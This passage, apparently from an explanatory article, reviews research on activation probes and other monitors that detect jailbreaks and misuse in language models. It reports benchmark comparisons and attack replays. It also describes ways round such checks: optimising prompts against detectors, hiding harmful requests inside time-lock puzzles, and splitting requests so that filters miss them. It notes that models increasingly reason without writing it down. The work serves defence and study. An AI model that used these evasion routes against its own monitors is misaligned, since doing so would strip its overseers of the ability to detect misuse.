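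Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with three general-purpose language models that read the text. They set all the thresholds to flag at most 5% of the benign conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, the best of the three language models, detected 72.7%.

This makes the probe look better than it would to an operator who only wants to know which conversations contain misuse. The probe caught 94.1% of those conversations and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe also flagged more of the benign passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. It had been trained on the same kind of labels that the test used, whereas the text monitors had only a written policy and one chance to apply it. The probe's advantage was clearer when thresholds were set to flag at most 1% of benign conversations, where it caught 80.2% of harmful conversations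 and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%.

At the 5% setting, the probe raised false alarms in 18 of 3,217 real, ordinary coding sessions (0.56%). Kimi K3 flagged only one, but it judged each session as a whole, while the probe could raise an alarm at every token. With an additional processor for the probe, Beam generated text only 0.6% more slowly at 64 simultaneous users.

#### What the replayed attacks measured

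Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts on Beam. When the researchers replayed the successful attacks with the probe switched on, only 0.56% of all attempts succeeded and went undetected by the probe through the end of the response.

Shade adapted its attacks to Beam's other safeguards but received no feedback on whether the probe would have flagged them. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that this was therefore a static test of the probe.

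The probe reduced Shade's successful attempts by 93%, but it reduced the number of harmful goals Shade could achieve by only 79%. Of its 88 goals, Shade achieved 77 at least once without the probe, and for 16 it had at least one success that the probe did not flag. An attacker who got feedback from the probe could look for the kinds of prompt that worked in those 16 cases.

### Looking for unusual activity instead of known harm

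Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI train their probes on examples of harm. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, also used labelled jailbreaks, but to find the layers where jailbreaks and harmless prompts differ most. They then made a small Llama model without refusal training skip those layers. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks, and the model still behaved normally on 94% of harmless prompts.

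A detector of unusual activity learns only what harmless prompts look like and flags anything that looks different, so in principle it can catch new kinds of attack. The recent versions for language models examine layers of neurons rather than rarely used connections.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tracks a prompt through the layers of a model. The detector uses a reference collection of harmless and openly malicious prompts. At each layer, it sorts them by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. A harmless prompt might produce the ranks 1, 1, 2 and 1 over four layers. A jailbreak tends to start near the malicious prompts and move towards the harmless ones, so its ranks might be 30, 22, 6 and 1. A standard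 outlier detector, fitted only to sequences from harmless prompts, then flags any sequence that looks different.

In this example, the last layer alone would not distinguish the two sequences, since both end at 1. The same pattern defeated many detectors of adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues hope to tell such sequences apart by how their values change across the layers.

On Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 5%. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for a bomb-shaped cake. Its training included no jailbreaks, but the method required the openly malicious prompts for comparison.

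Zhang and colleagues showed that attackers could defeat several earlier activation monitors by optimising prompts against them. Their own detector still caught 85% of jailbreaks in an adaptive test on another small model, Vicuna 7B. That is a good result, but they ran the test themselves, and nobody appears to have published an independent attack on the detector. The result may also partly reflect gradient masking, because ranks change in jumps. Gradient masking also made thermometer encoding appear robust.

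Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a simpler signal that needs no training. They converted the activations in the middle of a model into a provisional prediction of the next token, and calculated its entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and rises as it becomes less sure. In Llama and Qwen models, entropy fell more steadily from token to token in harmful prompts than in harmless ones. If it runs 5, 4, 4.5, 3, 2, it falls in three steps out of four, which gives a score of 0.75.

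This score separated harmful from ordinary prompts with an average AUC of 0.94 on both models. But when the researchers used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the AUC fell to about 0.35. A value below 0.5 means the harmless prompts usually received more suspicious scores than the harmful ones. The score apparently responds to how a prompt is constructed rather than whether it is harmful. Nikolenko and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks and describe their work as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector.

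### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Better data could improve all of these monitors, but there may be a limit it cannot remove. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The argument uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until someone does a set amount of computation. Suppose a puzzle takes a minute to solve, the model can spend a minute on a prompt, and the filter has one second. The attacker locks a harmful request inside the puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an innocent prompt. The model solves it and finds the request. No program that runs for only a second can tell this prompt from a harmless one, so the filter must either accept both or reject both.

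The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter has less computing time than the model, that harmless prompts vary enough for a puzzle to be hidden among them, and that the model solves the puzzle and acts on what it finds. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that today's chatbots are among them. Ball and colleagues also describe a setting in which filtering the answers is intractable, again under cryptographic assumptions.

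Still, the situation is familiar. Developers guard a large model with a small classifier because the small one is cheaper to run, and the attackers who split a request into fragments in 2025 relied on the model doing work that the input classifier did not do. The argument no longer applies if the operator gives the filter as much computing time as the model, but the filter then costs correspondingly more to run.

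Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside the model can guarantee safety. An activation probe works inside the model, so it may avoid this limit, and it may need less computation because it uses what the model has already computed. If the model has solved the puzzle that hides a request, its activations should contain some trace of that request. The proof does not guarantee that a probe could find the trace, or that an attacker could not disguise it.

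### How far Anthropic relies on reading activations

Developers also have reason to read activations when no attacker is involved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December 2026 why Anthropic's interpretability team now works mainly on uses that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra reveals less than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only text may therefore miss more in future, including misbehaviour that no user asked for.

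Anthropic runs production monitors that build on its interpretability research, including tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey judges that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
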